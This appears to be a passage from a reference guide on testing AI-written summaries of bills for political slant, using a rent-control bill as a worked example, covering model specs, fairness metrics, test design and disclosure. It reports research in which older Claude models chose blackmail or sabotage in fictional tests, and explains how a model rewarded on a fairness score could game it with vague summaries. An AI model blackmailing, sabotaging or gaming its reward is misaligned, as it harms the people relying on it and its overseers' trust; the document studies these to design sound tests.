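The largest developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI published its bias test, it said that the Spec's principle for political topics, "Seeking the Truth Together", commits it to keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules, so a user can override it. A landlords' association can therefore ask ChatGPT for something like Summary B and get it. The same list includes a rule against helping with targeted manipulation of political views.

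*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document for Claude, relies more on judgement. In it, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they generally prefer to cultivate good values because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. On political topics, the January 2026 version asks Claude to be even-handed and factually complete, to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones.

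The last of these requests applies directly to a summary, since it would remove "protects" from A and probably "price controls" from B. The others help less with choosing what to include. A model that is objective, even-handed and polite must still decide whether to use the last ten words for the fines or for the right to withhold rent. An agency's prompt could settle such cases with narrower rules, such as always stating exemptions and expiry dates. These rules are also easier to audit than judgement, because a checker can tell whether the model followed them.

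### Does neutrality learned in conversation reach summaries?

Much of the training and testing for political neutrality uses conversations in which a user asks about abortion or taxes. Researchers don't yet know whether the effects of this training carry over to summaries of bills, and the best evidence comes from research on quite different behaviour.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why older Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in dilemmas much like those in the test reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on close copies of the test did not improve the model's results on a broader audit. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model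 advised users about ethical problems they faced, worked as well on the test and better on the audit.

They also found that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training took the form of chat, which had been enough for chatbots but did not reliably carry over when the model worked as an agent with access to email and other tools. Adding tool descriptions to the chat training helped, even though the tasks didn't need the tools. Summarising a 90-page bill also differs from chat, though the difference may be smaller. By analogy, a developer who wants neutral summaries should include long documents in the neutrality training.

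Other research is mixed on how reliably training shapes a model's behaviour. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents design training methods for ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and score each method on several tests at once. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not used. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical final training could adopt different values if they had earlier trained on documents about different behaviour guidelines. An agency therefore can't rely only on the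 examples in a model's final training to predict how it will treat bills.

Neutrality could also carry over to summaries in an unhelpful form. Askell and Carlsmith warn that teaching Claude a narrow rule can change its character broadly. For example, a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic might teach the model to protect itself instead of helping the user. Similarly, a model that has learned to answer questions about rent control with "people disagree" might summarize the rent bill as "addressing a debated issue" and leave out the 5%.

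A developer could largely settle whether training a model to be neutral in political conversations also makes its summaries neutral. It would train three copies of the model, one on neutral political conversations, one on neutral summaries and one on both, then test how neutrally each copy summarizes bills that appeared in none of the training. If the first copy did as well as the third, neutrality would have transferred from conversations to summaries.

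### What happens when a developer rewards one measure

A model trained to maximise a measure will tend to exploit whatever the measure leaves out. Lee and colleagues' framing score counts emotional words, so "The bill makes changes to the law on rental housing" would get a nearly perfect score. Li and colleagues' measure has a similar gap:

> Imbalance = the average, over all groups, of |the group's mean coverage − the mean coverage of all documents|

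If the summary of a consultation is "People commented on the rent bill", every letter supports it about equally, so each group's coverage matches the overall mean and the imbalance is about zero. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring quality separately, but a developer who used only their fairness score as a reward might train a model to write summaries this vague.

False balance can arise in the same way. One of Huang and colleagues' measures gives the best score to a summary with equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sentences, whatever the sources contained. Another favors a summary that matches the sources' proportions. No summary of a consultation with 950 tenants and 50 landlords could score well on both, so whoever chooses the reward also decides whether the two groups get equal or proportional space.

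In his audit of Canada's AI consultation, Mahajan measured the distance between the full set of responses and various possible summaries, with lower scores meaning a closer match. On education, the official summary scored 0.706, and a set of real responses picked to score well got 0.594. The extreme case was the averages of his software's groups of similar responses, which got the best score, 0.488, even though they are lists of numbers that nobody could read as a summary. Mahajan also offers an open-source tool that lets officials revise a summary and see how its scores change. It could help them find missing views, provided they don't treat a better score as the goal.

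The coverage gap would be a bad reward too, because an uninformative summary can have a gap of zero. A better reward is the coverage for whichever panel the summary serves worse. The table uses the tenant and landlord panels' weights from earlier.

| Provisions mentioned | Coverage gap | Coverage for the worse-served panel |
|---|---|---|
| Repair fund and expiry | 0 | 15 |
| Cap and right to withhold rent (A) | 25 | 40 |
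| Cap and fines (B) | 15 | 45 |
| Cap, right to withhold rent and fines | 5 | 70 |

A vague summary scores close to zero on this measure, and the model can't improve its score by taking information away from the better-served side. It could still raise its score by naming topics without saying anything about them, as in "The bill covers rents, repairs, fines and exemptions". The checker should give full credit only if the summary states what the provision does, including any figures. The developer also needs a penalty for unsupported claims and a word limit, since the easiest way to raise coverage is to write more.

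### A checking procedure

The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis. Its parts come from the research described so far, but nobody has tested the combination.

1. List the bill's provisions, including every exemption, condition and expiry date. Two people do this separately and settle their differences before either sees a summary.
2. Ask panels from opposed groups to weight the provisions by choosing repeatedly which of two they would keep.
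3. Check each claim in the summary against the bill and the laws it amends. A person reviews every claim that the software flags and a random sample of the rest.
4. Compute each panel's coverage and the gap between them. Record missing exemptions, conditions and expiry dates separately.
5. Change the sponsor's party, leave everything else alone and summarise the bill again.
6. Compare summaries of mirror-image bills, which make opposite changes to the same law.
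7. Repeat every run at least five times, with the prompt, settings and length that the public will get.
8. Give summaries to readers from each group. Ask them what the bill does, and compare their support for it with that of people who read the full provisions.

An agency could apply steps 1, 3 and 4 to any summary important enough to justify a few hours' work. The full procedure is for testing a tool on a sample of bills, and the agency should repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model or someone edits the prompt.

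If the sponsor's party affects the summary, the software can delete the sponsor's name before the model receives the bill and add it back afterwards.

Mirror-image bills take more work. The rent bill's mirror image could repeal the cap, the right to withhold rent and the fines in a state that already has all three. Landlords would then be the supporters and tenants the opponents. For each bill, the tester subtracts the opponents' coverage from the supporters' and compares the two results.

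| Summariser | Supporters' lead on the rent bill | Supporters' lead on its mirror image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours tenants | +25 | −15 | 40 |
| Favours whoever proposes the bill | +25 | +25 | 0 |

The second summariser passes a test that measures only the difference, although both of its summaries are slanted. It treats the parties alike but favours every sponsor, which in most legislatures would mostly help the government. Testers should therefore publish the average lead as well as the difference.

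Few real bills have an exact mirror image, so lawyers would have to write many of the pairs, perhaps from drafts by a model. Some changes have no true opposite. Abolishing a court ends cases already in progress, for example, while creating one does not. The lawyers should drop such pairs before anyone sees the summaries.

### How many bills to test

One pair of bills proves little, because the provisions of one may simply be easier to summarise. Suppose that an agency wants to detect a mean difference of 5 points between paired bills, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a test at the 5% level, the number of pairs is:

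> *n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 20 ÷ 5)² = (2.8 × 20 ÷ 5)² = 11.2² ≈ 125.4, or 126 pairs

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. The standard deviation is an assumption, so the agency should check it on 20 or 30 pairs first. If the standard deviation were 30 points instead of 20, the agency would need 283 pairs. If it were still 20, detecting a difference of 2.5 points instead of 5 would take 502 pairs.

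With 126 pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the result. If the measured difference were 1 point, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2.5 to 4.5 points. The agency could then rule out a difference of 5 points, but it could not say that the tool was neutral.

Repeating runs only slightly reduces the number of pairs needed. A standard deviation of 20 means a variance of 400. Suppose 300 comes from real differences between pairs and 100 from the randomness of individual runs. Averaging five runs per pair cuts the variance from randomness to 20 and the total to 320, so the agency would still need 101 pairs, compared with 126 for single runs. Treating five runs of 126 pairs as 630 separate results would make the test look far more precise than it is.

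The agency should also keep some of the pairs secret. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like those in a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere, and a vendor with access to all 126 pairs could do that by accident. Testing on new bills also offers some protection, since a model can't have trained on bills written after its training ended.

### Who chooses the panels

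Whoever chooses the panels has much influence over the result. A housing minister who picked friendly landlords could make a flattering summary of the rent bill look balanced. The vendor benefits from panels whose members agree, because a small disagreement limits how large the gap can be. A legislature's nonpartisan research office would be a better choice to select the panels, though it may be reluctant to approve a tool that could replace its staff.

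The bill's sponsor and its leading opponent could each name up to three affected groups, and the research office could draw members of each group at random so that neither politician picks individuals. An opponent of the rent bill might name developers, who would be left out if the panels included only tenants and landlords. The office should also accept suggestions from the public, because both politicians may overlook the same group. With more than two panels, the tester can report the coverage of the best-served and worst-served groups.

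People with no stake in the issue could replace the opposed panels for some tasks. Lee and colleagues asked annotators from outside the United States who considered themselves unbiased towards American parties which of two summaries was more slanted. The majority's choice matched the framing score 80% of the time. Outsiders may be good at spotting loaded words, but they are less likely to know that a landlord with a ten-year-old building needs to hear about the exemption.

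### What to publish with a summary

A reader who suspects a slant needs enough information to check it. An agency could publish the following with each summary:

- the exact version of the model, the date and the full prompt, including any standing instructions;
- a link from each sentence to the provisions it describes;
- the headings of the provisions that the summary leaves out;
- the name of anyone who edited the text, and what they changed;
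- the tool's latest test results, with the panels' weights and the number of bills.

Links make false claims easy to find, but when the summary omits a provision, there is no sentence to link from. The list of omitted headings shows readers what is missing and takes little effort to add. For Summary A, the list would be "newer buildings, repair fund, fines, expiry", and a landlord would see at once what to look up. Lee and colleagues similarly advise against presenting an automatically generated neutral summary without its sources.

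If an agency publishes its prompt, drafters could write bills to suit it. For example, if the prompt told the model to quote each bill's stated purpose, sponsors would put more effort into wording it. Keeping the prompt secret would be worse, because nobody outside the agency could tell whether a slant came from the model or from the instructions. U.S. federal procurement rules let agencies ask vendors for system prompts and bias results but do not require either, so an agency that wants to publish them should put that in the contract.

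### One summary or several

Instead of a single neutral text, an agency could publish a clearly labelled summary for each side. Each could state its side's concerns at full strength, and readers would know from the label that it didn't represent the whole bill. Ri and colleagues' system produces summaries of this kind, but someone who read the summaries for both sides would still miss many of each side's main points. Many people would read only their own side's summary, and labels seem to offer limited protection against slant.

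A combination looks better. A common summary comes first and covers what any of the panels considers essential, followed by short notes for particular groups. For the rent bill, it could read:

> Landlords may raise rents by no more than 5% a year, except in buildings less than 15 years old. Tenants may withhold rent over unrepaired defects. Landlords who break the rules face fines of up to $10,000, and a $40 million fund helps landlords pay for repairs. The law expires after four years. Tenants can check the age of their building to find out whether the cap applies. Landlords who can't afford a repair can look into the fund before a tenant withholds rent.

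The notes add advice for each group, but every provision they cover is also in the common text, so a tenant who skips the landlords' note misses nothing about what the law does. For a long bill, some provisions would have to appear only in the notes, and the common text should then mention that those provisions exist.

Researchers could easily test whether readers would learn more from this format. They could randomly give tenants and landlords the common text alone, the two one-sided summaries, or the combination, and ask everyone the same ten questions about the bill. For each reader, half the questions should cover provisions that matter mainly to the other group, because one-sided summaries are most likely to fail on those.
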